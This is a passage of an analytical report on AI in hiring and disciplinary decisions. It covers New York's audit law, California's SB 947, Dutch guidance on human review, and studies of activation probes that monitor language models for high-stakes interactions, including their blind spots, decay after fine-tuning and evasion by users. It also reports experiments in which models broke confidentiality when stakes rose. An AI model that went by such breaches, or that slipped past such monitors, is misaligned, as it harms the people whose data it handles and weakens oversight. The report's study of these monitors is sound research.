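There is some evidence that employers withheld bad results. US regulators often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer could reasonably fear a federal discrimination suit more than the city's fines,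 which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The auditors' impressions can't establish how many employers withheld bad results.

A language model could repeat the students' search across thousands of websites in a day. It would face the same limit, because a careers page doesn't show how much weight recruiters give a score.

### What the city's inspectors missed

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software ranked them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department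 had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

Even without any errors, those reviews could have missed employers that wrongly decided they needed no audit. The department has since promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration can show that a program ranks people, but to find out how recruiters use the ranking, inspectors would also need records of who was hired and why.

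### A reviewer who only signs

The easiest way to stay below a threshold for automation is to add a person who approves whatever the software produces. The New York law covers an employer that relies solely on a ranking, but the employer could have someone glance at each CV and then claim that the CV was another factor in the decision.

A large number of applications can tempt an employer to have staff merely sign off on the software's results. The hospital system NYU Langone Health wrote in a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them. It was objecting to the ten-day notice period, and nothing in the comment suggests that its staff do this. But with that many applications, two reviewers each working 1,800 hours a year would have about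 35 seconds per application. Software could calculate this from staffing records without any information about the applicants.

European regulators had already said in their guidelines on Article 22 that a deployer can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, turns this principle into questions for people designing the review. Do reviewers have more information than the algorithm? Can they correct its data? On what basis may they overrule the algorithm?

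In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A reviewer might quickly see that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. In another, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers may read every file carefully, but they aren't free to reach their own conclusion.

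The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A reviewer can notice the dentist appointment without understanding the algorithm, although they couldn't tell whether it had also made a subtler mistake. It therefore seems too strong to say, as some respondents to the consultation did, that review can't be meaningful at all when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*).

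These questions help an organization that wants a real review, but an organization that only wants a formal sign-off can answer yes to all of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's similar checklist for EU institutions (EDPS, 2026) is also a self-assessment tool and is expressly not a formal test of compliance.

### California's duty to corroborate

California goes further by specifying in law what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

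Lawmakers weakened this duty as they revised the bill. The table draws on an earlier analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), and the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page.

| Version | When a person must review | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | The output assists the decision | Investigate independently and compile supporting information |
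| June 2026 | The employer relies primarily on the output | Investigate independently |
| Final law | The employer relies primarily on the output | Corroborate it, using the system's own data or other information |

The last change matters most for the employee with the dentist appointment. Suppose the software recommends a warning for 14 late arrivals. A reviewer can corroborate that output by opening the time log the software used and counting 14 late arrivals, but the log doesn't include appointments. An independent investigation would probably have included asking the employee about the late arrivals.

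The final duty would catch a program that miscounted or confused two employees. A reviewer who happened to know about the appointment would also have to treat the output as incomplete or misleading, but the law doesn't require anyone to find out whether there was an appointment.

Successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) page show that lawmakers also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation" from the main duties. The June version expressly included independent contractors. The bill may therefore exclude drivers who work as contractors for Uber or Lyft, both of which opposed it.

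### What override rates can prove

An obvious way to detect reviewers who simply approve whatever the software recommends is to measure the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the recommendation. Neither Local Law 144 nor SB 947 requires employers to publish this rate, and little evidence is available.

Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or 12% of the total, let the AI make final decisions without human input, so their override rate is zero. The figures don't show how often the other managers disagreed with the AI.

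According to the Dutch benefits agency's files, officials did not cut or stop the benefit in 30 to 40% of the cases that the risk model picked. This is not strictly an override rate, because the model selected files and did not recommend cuts. But a regulator who saw only that number might have concluded that the officials were exercising independent judgment, even though the officials couldn't see why the model had picked a family.

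A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Two employers could each have software that recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants and reviewers who overturn 20 of those rejections, or 2%. The first employer's software might have made only 20 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught, while the second's made 200, leaving 180 applicants wrongly rejected.

Telling the two employers apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. The Dutch draft discusses planting errors among the cases as well as counting rejections, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). If each employer added 50 faulty recommendations, the first employer's reviewers should catch nearly all of them and the second's about five.

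The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though. The Dutch draft mentions a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which an attentive person will spot. The missing dentist appointment is much harder to spot because nothing in the file looks wrong. Planted errors are also a better test of whether reviewers notice mistakes than of whether they can overrule the system. A reviewer may notice a mistake and approve the output anyway because their manager complains whenever they depart from the recommendation. An employer could check for this by having reviewers judge a sample of cases before they see the recommendation, then comparing those judgments with their final decisions.

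If a law required a minimum override rate of, say, 5%, employers could meet it by telling staff to overturn a few borderline cases each week. Which recommendations reviewers overturn would be more informative than how often they do it. In the Dutch example, the insurance intermediary's reviewers might often overturn recommendations to pay but almost never overturn recommendations to refuse. Their override rate would look respectable even though their reviews gave policyholders no protection.

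### One decision in several steps

An organization can also divide a serious decision into steps that each look minor. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice feared that companies would get around Article 22 this way, by treating the credit score as only a preparatory step.

The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, states that screening at any point in the hiring process counts as an employment decision. An employer whose software discards most CVs is therefore not exempt from the audit just because a manager interviews the remaining candidates.

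According to the same document, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees up for promotion, so an employer may, without an audit, use software to search a bank of CVs and choose whom to invite to apply. For example, an employer might have 2,000 CVs on file. Its software picks 100 people to invite, 60 of them apply, and a recruiter reads all 60 applications without any software. The software passed over 1,900 people, but the law would not require an audit to check whether it favoured men, because the employer has used no covered tool.

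The department has a reasonable argument for this limit, since people who haven't applied for a job haven't been refused one. They also lose little if the employer advertises the vacancy and considers everyone who responds, but they lose much more if it fills its jobs only by invitation.

The Dutch data protection authority counts selection as a decision. In August 2025, it urgently asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 (Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, which explains the request, sets conditions for automated risk selection that has no specific legal basis. The office must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, then check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.

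A stakes classifier could handle divided decisions if it followed each person from the first list to the final outcome. In the example, it would compare the 2,000 people on file with the person who got the job. The search tool and the application system, which may come from different vendors, would need to use the same identifier for each person. The comparison would be impossible if the employer deleted the search results after sending the invitations.

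### A ranking that is only advice

Third, an employer can change only its description of the process, by saying that recruiters treat the ranking as one consideration among many. Wright and colleagues found statements in which employers assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools. That assurance isn't enough to avoid the law, which also covers a tool that is given more weight than any other factor.

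An employer can also adjust the weights, much as a Canadian department just above a cut-off can adjust its answers. For example, it might combine three scores, each out of 100, weighting the software's at 30% and those for the interview and experience at 35% each. The software's score counts least on paper, so the law doesn't apply.

But a criterion influences a ranking only if applicants' marks differ. If interviewers give everyone between 70 and 74, the interview can separate two applicants by at most 1.4 points in the total. If marks for experience run from 60 to 70, experience can separate them by at most 3.5 points. Software scores that run from 10 to 90 can separate them by 24 points, so the software's score determines most comparisons despite having the smallest weight. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because cautious interviewers often give similar marks. The employer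 could detect it by recalculating the ranking without the software's score and counting how many of the chosen applicants change.

Under SB 947, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep the records needed for such a recalculation, much as the German presumption gives credit agencies a reason to ask lenders how they use scores.

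The employee still has to find out that a system was involved. The law requires a notice only from employers that relied primarily on the system, and, as in New York, each employer is the first to decide whether it did. An employer that describes its software's output as advice will send no notice. The Labor Commissioner can investigate, but would need a reason to choose that employer.

Wright and colleagues would remove the employer's judgment by covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, whatever the employer says about its use. An inspector could then establish coverage from a demonstration of the software, and a program could do so from the software's outputs. However, employers would have to audit scores that recruiters ignore, and would lose one incentive to rely on scores less. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a yearly audit. They would be harder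 to justify if coverage also meant a ban on deciding without a human, as it often does under Article 22.

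## An experiment in reading stakes from a model's internal states

Most of the tests so far depend on how employers, vendors and government departments describe their use of software, and those descriptions can be wrong. A monitor that examines each interaction depends on them much less. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor of this kind that needs very little computing power. It uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a request.

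They call an interaction high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have substantial real-world consequences. They did not take this definition from any law.

### What a probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, where each token has 8,192 numbers. A token's activations also depend on the text before it, so "dismiss" has different activations in "Which employee should we dismiss?" and "Which pop-up should we dismiss?"

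A probe multiplies each of a token's numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. A mean probe then takes the average. If a₁ to a_S are the activations of the S tokens and θ is the list of weights, the calculation is:

score = (θ·a₁ + θ·a₂ + … + θ·a_S) / S

The probe converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model, until high-stakes texts tend to get numbers near 1 and low-stakes texts numbers near 0.

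An attention probe has a second list of weights, θ_q, which determines how much each token counts:

score = w₁(θ_v·a₁) + … + w_S(θ_v·a_S), where w_s = e^(θ_q·a_s) / (e^(θ_q·a₁) + … + e^(θ_q·a_S))

Suppose each word in "Which employee should we dismiss" is one token. "Dismiss" scores 4 and the other four words score −1 each. The mean is 0, which converts to a probability of 50%. An attention probe that gives "dismiss" 60% of the weight and the others 10% each produces a score of 2, which converts to 88%. Weighting words this way helps when a few words in a long text matter most, but it can make the score less accurate if the probe gives most of the weight to the wrong words.

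Probes that used the whole text did better than those that relied on the last token or the highest-scoring part, probably because stakes usually depend on context. The attention probe did best in development, so McKenzie and colleagues used it for most of their experiments.

An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison leaves out the work of computing the activations, because the chatbot has to compute them anyway to answer. An employer that runs its own model has access to the activations, but one that uses a chatbot over the internet usually doesn't, so the provider would have to run the probe.

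### Texts that GPT-4o wrote and labeled

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. It first generated pairs of situations, each with one high-stakes and one low-stakes situation. In the high-stakes half of one pair, a teacher and her pupils find dead fish near a chemical plant that is illegally discharging waste. In the low-stakes half, a teacher tries to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then generated texts that someone in each situation might write, varying the language, length, style and tone. About 8,000 texts remained after filtering.

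GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o rated with low confidence. They also removed texts with the most revealing words, because a probe might otherwise learn only that "crisis" means high stakes and "whiskers" means low stakes.

They then tested the probe on six existing datasets:

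| Test set | Contents | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

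GPT-4o labeled these sets the same way. McKenzie and colleagues again discarded the ambiguous cases, then balanced each set so that half the cases were high-stakes.

To check the labels, the researchers rated 20 cases from each set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the labels but with each other on only 77.6%, even though unclear cases had already been removed. This suggests that GPT-4o's labels were reasonable but that the concept is vague. On Aya Redteaming, where cultural knowledge often matters, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

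### Good rankings and missed cases

The study's main measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen high-stakes case a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The attention probe averaged 0.916 on the six test sets and scored above 0.99 on synthetic texts like those it was trained on.

This put it roughly level with monitoring models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B whether a conversation was high-stakes, it did better, although the paper gives its average as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another.

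An AUROC of 0.916 is impressive for a method that takes so little compute. But it also means that, on average, 8.4% of harmless cases score higher than a given high-stakes case. Among 99,000 harmless requests, that is about 8,300.

A deployer needs a threshold for flagging cases as well as a ranking of them by stakes. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught 43% of high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. Much stronger models are available as of December 2026, so such a monitor could probably catch more than 55% now.

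### How many flags would be right

Half of the test cases were high-stakes, but the share would be far smaller for most workplace chatbots. The table applies the probe's 43% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate to 100,000 interactions with different shares of high-stakes cases.

| Share that is high-stakes | High-stakes cases | Found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
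| 50% | 50,000 | 21,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,300 | 900 | 83% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 430 | 990 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 43 | 999 | 4% |

At a base rate of 1%, the probe flags 430 of the 1,000 serious interactions and raises 990 false alarms. The best language-model monitor would flag 550 with the same number of false alarms, so about 36% of its flags would be right. With either method, most of the flagged requests that people review would be harmless.

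### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A threshold that produces 1% false positives is a convention, and a deployer could instead base its threshold on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an interaction is serious, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the interaction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the flag is wrong if the interaction is harmless. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

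p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false alarm costs €5 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs €100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Flagging an interaction with a 10% chance of being serious costs €4.50 on average, while ignoring it costs €10. With a 3% chance, flagging costs €4.85 and ignoring it costs €3.

The deployer should adjust the probe's output for how rare serious interactions are before comparing it with the 4.8% threshold. Suppose the output is an accurate probability for data that are half high-stakes, like the test sets. If real traffic has 99 harmless interactions for every serious one, the real odds are 99 times lower than the output implies. An output of 83%, or odds of about 5 to 1, then corresponds to real odds of about 1 to 20, or 4.8%. A deployer that flagged every output above 4.8% would flag interactions with a real chance of being serious as low as about 1 in 2,000.

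*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of a different kind of classifier, reports that this type of correction repairs probabilities when developers have balanced their data by discarding common cases. The outputs of McKenzie and colleagues' probe were also mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's ratings, and they were especially unreliable on the mental health posts and doctor–patient conversations. A deployer would therefore have to check them against a labeled sample of its own traffic.

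### The cost of flagging too much

Trying to catch as many serious cases as possible can be a mistake even if a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. The next table shows why, using the same costs of €5 for a false alarm and €100 for a miss, and a base rate of 1%. The detection rates for the 5% and 20% thresholds are invented.

| Harmless interactions flagged | Serious interactions found | Misses | False alarms | Cost of errors |
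|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 0 | €100,000 |
| 1% | 43% | 570 | 990 | €61,950 |
| 5% | 70% | 300 | 4,950 | €54,750 |
| 20% | 90% | 100 | 19,800 | €109,000 |
| All | All | 0 | 99,000 | €495,000 |

The monitor that finds 90% of the serious interactions costs more than having no monitor. It produces 20,700 flags a month. If each takes six minutes to review, the work takes 2,070 hours, which would require about 13 full-time employees. With fewer staff, reviewers would soon stop checking the flags carefully.

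A false alarm can also harm the user. If a flag leads to human review, a stranger reads a conversation that may be private. False alarms would affect some users more than others. McKenzie and colleagues found them on longer posts about depressive episodes, including posts in which people described how they coped. If a flag blocked the answer, people writing about their mental health would lose access more often than people asking about routine topics such as spreadsheets.

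### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

False alarms are much less of a burden if a second model checks them before a person does. McKenzie and colleagues tested a two-stage design in which the probe scores every interaction and a larger model examines the cases closest to the median probe score. The final score for those cases is the average of the probe's score and the larger model's. This typically matched the larger model's accuracy with a half to a third of the computation, or improved on it with the same amount. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, where adding the probe saved computation but did not improve the best result.

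Sending cases near the median to the larger model made sense in this experiment because half of all the cases were high-stakes, so the two groups met near the middle of the ranking. In traffic that is 1% high-stakes, the median interaction is almost certainly harmless. If the deployer ranked 100,000 interactions and sent the middle 10% to the larger model, it would examine ranks 45,001 to 55,000, while most of the 1,000 serious interactions would be much nearer the top. McKenzie and colleagues also do not recommend their arrangement for real use, because a high-stakes label would normally be the start of further checks rather than the final result.

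*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical design from Google DeepMind, which uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system clears interactions that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to a language model. One version made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, its chatbot.

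When they chose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. This is compatible with the example in which a miss is worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. If 1,000 of 100,000 interactions are serious, one percentage point of false positives is 990 false alarms, while one percentage point of misses is 10 missed cases. Even with a weight of ten on the false-positive rate, each missed case would count about ten times as much as each false alarm.

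In the €5 and €100 example, suppose the probe sends the second model the 900 serious and 19,800 harmless interactions from the 20% row. If the second model confirms 80% of the serious ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive 720 correct flags and 396 false alarms, so about 65% of the flags are right. The cost of errors falls to €29,980. The 2% may be optimistic, because the harmless cases that mislead the probe could also mislead the second model.

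If the second model costs one cent per interaction, the probe saves the deployer less than €800 a month compared with sending all 100,000 interactions to the second model. A company of this size might reasonably skip the probe, but the saving matters more to a provider with billions of conversations.

### What newer studies add

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on the same high-stakes data, apparently using only the medical reports. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.94, or 0.96 when combined with a word-based classifier. With the threshold set to keep false positives below 5%, the probe alone caught 50% of high-stakes cases, and the combination caught 64%.

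The detection rate was low partly because the threshold was cautious. Gao had only 69 low-stakes examples for choosing it and wanted 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would stay within the limit, so the actual rate was below 1%. At that confidence level, a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent examples, and a 1% limit requires at least 299.

Gao also points out that false alarms add up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Checks of the same conversation are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. Still, a deployer should measure false alarms per conversation if reviewers handle whole conversations.

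A repeat of the experiment on a smaller model had weaker results. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 3,000 of the original synthetic texts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Their best probe scored above 0.99 on similar texts but only 0.77 on the Anthropic conversations, where the original attention probe had scored 0.95. They suggest that the size of the model explains the gap, but it is probably only part of the explanation, since McKenzie and colleagues averaged 0.887 over all six test sets with a probe on the same small model. Details such as the choice of layer and the amount of training data may matter too.

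Probes can also work less well after a company adapts its model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, then compressed or fine-tuned the models without changing the probes. Compression did little damage, but fine-tuning often did a lot. Across all the updates, the high-stakes probe's median AUROC loss was only 0.014, but the share of serious cases it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. A deployer that checked only the AUROC could miss this drop. Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired the probes in every case that needed it, without new labels.

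Long inputs are another weakness for probes. Kramár and colleagues found that many probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, although new designs helped. This would matter for a chatbot that reads entire personnel files. Probes also remain vulnerable to users who try to evade them.

### Calm wording and missing context

Wording can cause errors even when nobody is trying to evade the probe. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but removing the word "emergency" changed the classification. Humour or reassuring language could lower the score of a serious request.

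This could be a problem for workplace decisions, which people often describe in flat office language. GPT-4o wrote the training texts in casual, overly polite, vulnerable and angry tones, but a manager is more likely to write, "Please mark the bottom three for non-renewal." There is some evidence that the probe can work on dry prose. MT Samples, the set of medical reports, was the only dataset on which it caught a large share of serious cases at a 1% false-positive rate. But medical reports mention diseases and injuries, while a list of contracts may contain nothing alarming.

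Sometimes the text doesn't show the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that looks up share prices for a financial company. The request is routine, but the company may trade on the answer. Cases like this caused many misses on ToolACE.

Discarding the ambiguous cases also made the results look better than they would be in practice. A deployer can't discard the interactions that GPT-4o would rate 5 out of 10. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 interactions are ambiguous and the probe flags a fifth of them. That adds 1,000 flags to the 1,420 in the earlier example, and nobody can say how many of the added flags are right. Legal disputes are mostly about ambiguous cases, such as ride assignment, on which the Amsterdam courts disagreed.

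### Serious harm and legal effect

Even a perfect probe for high stakes would be an unreliable guide to Article 22 of the GDPR. McKenzie and colleagues label an interaction high-stakes if it could lead to harm to anyone, by any route, whereas the GDPR's test is whether a decision about a particular person has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The table compares the two criteria for six requests to an AI assistant.

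| Request | Could it lead to serious harm? | Does it involve a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether a dam is about to fail | Yes | No, because it isn't a decision about a particular person |
| Work out a safe dose of medicine for the user's child | Yes | Usually not, because the user is asking for advice |
| Refuse a family's housing benefit | Yes | Yes |
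| Cancel a customer's £4 magazine subscription | No | Yes, because it ends a contract |
| Report a benefit claimant as a possible fraudster | Yes, though the text may not show it | Yes, if the report has consequences like those in the SyRI case |
| Sort five "profiles" by reliability | Not as far as the text shows | Yes, if jobs depend on the ranking |

The dam example comes from the training data, and the probe correctly learned to classify it as high-stakes. But for a company using the probe to find decisions under Article 22, it would be a false alarm. The magazine subscription would be a miss, although few people would mind if the probe overlooked it.

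According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the Hague court found that submitting a SyRI risk report had a significant effect but not a legal one. A classifier that detected only changes in rights would have missed this effect, though one that detected harm might have caught it if the text had described what the authorities would do next.

When a model ranks profiles for an employer, its activations can't show how the employer will use the ranking, so the probe has no direct evidence of the stakes or of how much of the decision the machine makes.

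### Training a probe on lawyers' labels

A developer could replace GPT-4o's labels with lawyers' answers to the legal question, and might not need many of them. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that high-stakes probes on one model stopped improving noticeably after 110 to 170 synthetic examples. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation also worked well on other kinds. The test labels came from GPT-4o, so these results measure how many examples a probe needs to learn to predict GPT-4o's high-stakes labels.

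Legal effect may be harder to learn. In the same study, probes that detected whether a chatbot had followed its instructions needed several times as many examples, because examples of one kind of failure did little to help them detect another. Training a probe on refused loans might likewise do little to help it classify shift changes or closed accounts. The developer would then need examples from every field.

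Examples from the deployer's own traffic help too. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probe would be used raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of those examples were high-stakes. If only 1% of requests were high-stakes, a lawyer would have to read about 12,800 randomly chosen requests to find the 128 needed for a set of 256.

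The lawyer might need fewer positive examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes probes trained to detect spam and dishonesty with only one to ten positive examples. On average, the probes did better with hundreds or thousands of negative examples than with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. An employer with five known dismissal requests and thousands of harmless requests could try the same approach, although spam is much easier to recognize than a similarly significant effect.

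Lawyers would also have to label the disputed cases that McKenzie and colleagues removed. If two of three lawyers considered a shift change significant, the developer could train the probe on a label of 0.67 instead of a yes or no. The probe might then learn which kinds of request lawyers disagree about.

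## What language models are told about stakes, and how they act

A probe only produces a score, and somebody has to decide how to use it. A language model can respond to the stakes itself by adding a warning, asking a question or declining to continue. Its developer can train it to do this and can also set rules for the customers who use it.

### Rules for customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict high-stakes uses of their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows high-risk uses on certain conditions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits certain automated decisions made without human supervision.

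| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Twelve examples, including employment, credit, housing, migration and critical infrastructure | Eleven areas, with the covered tasks listed for each | Seven examples, including employment, finance, insurance and social welfare |
| Minimum effect | The action materially affects rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests | None, if the task is listed | The decision has a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" |
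| Human role | Review | A qualified person reviews the output and can change it | Supervision |

Anthropic's rules, much like California's, list specific high-risk uses. Ranking job candidates is one, and so is setting an employee's shifts, however few hours change. Closing the account of someone who sells furniture online is not listed, but it could fall under OpenAI's policy, which has an open-ended standard and gives its fields only as examples.

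The policies also differ on favourable decisions. Google restricts only detrimental decisions. Anthropic lets customers skip human review when they pay an insurance claim or grant a public benefit, provided the decision is wholly favourable, but it has no such exception for approving a loan. An exception for favourable decisions would be of little use in hiring, because ranking one applicant higher means ranking another lower.

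Both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently extended their rules. A year ago, OpenAI's *Usage policies* referred to high-stakes "decisions". The current text refers to "actions", including transactions and submissions, which matters for software that can send a payment or file a form. Anthropic previously applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses, according to its *Usage Policy update*. That arguably left out a ranking of job candidates that only recruiters see. The current version took effect on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). It applies to anyone who uses the company's products for a listed recommendation and requires the customer to tell the person affected that AI was involved.

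All three policies place the duty on the customer. This makes sense because the customer knows what the output is for and who will review it. It also means customers classify their own uses, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. The developers still look for violations. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes using both automated systems and human review.

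### Guidelines for the model

Developers also write guidelines for the models themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Its example is a user who writes "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

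That instruction protects users when the model misinterprets their requests, but it does less to protect other people. If a manager asks an email assistant which two employees to let go, the model may interpret the request correctly, but the employees are still at risk.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) explains that this approach relies on high-level principles and does not try to specify the right action for every situation. The model therefore has to work out what a principle requires in each case.

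For the manager's request, a model would have to notice that jobs are at stake, weigh the harm of a wrong dismissal against the harm of a delay, and then stop or ask a question if the files didn't support an answer. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and three experiments from 2026 each mainly test a different one.

### Noticing: the same rule at different stakes

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi provide indirect evidence on whether models notice stakes. They wrote 18 sets of dilemmas about honesty, autonomy or confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each set had eight versions, which varied whether the stakes were low or high, whether the model decided or only advised, and whether the text named the profession or left the model to infer it. The higher stakes were never high enough to change what the professional rule required, so the right action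 stayed the same.

Twelve models answered every version ten times. Three language models then judged whether the recommended action followed the professional rule. The average score was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes.

Results varied widely around the average. The 12 models, four professions and three values make 144 combinations. In 43 of them, the scores at high and low stakes differed by more than 20 percentage points. Models scored higher at high stakes in 38 of these and at low stakes in the other five.

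Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% on honesty towards patients when the information was serious but only 8.8% when it seemed minor, though a doctor's duty to be open applies in both cases. On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30%, even though the danger was not grave enough to justify breaking confidentiality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models disclose more as a situation appears more severe, which improves honesty but harms confidentiality.

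Many models therefore responded to the stakes, but in ways they should not have. The results don't show how often models detect stakes, because a model that gave the same answer twice may have missed the difference or correctly ignored it.

The model scored 89.0% when told to decide and 88.1% when told to advise. The small difference is reasonable here, since the same professional rule applied to both roles. But many tests of a decision's significance depend on whether a human really makes the decision, and this result gives deployers no reason to expect a model to take more care when nobody will check its work.

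Three of the 12 tested models served as the judges, and they agreed only moderately. The overall gap between high and low stakes was still 9 to 11 points when any one judge was used alone. One dramatic result, on institutional secrets in national security, disappeared with one judge's ratings. No doctors, lawyers or other professionals from these fields checked the scenarios. The prompt also forbade models to refuse or hand the decision back, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done either.

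### Weighing: what a missed emergency costs

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used descriptions of patients who might need emergency care to test how models weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then asked for recommendations again, this time telling the model how serious one error was relative to the other, for example that missing an emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral.

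The threshold formula for probes applies here too. If a model is told that missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, it should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If it is told that both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A patient with a 20% chance should therefore go to hospital under the first instruction but not under the second.

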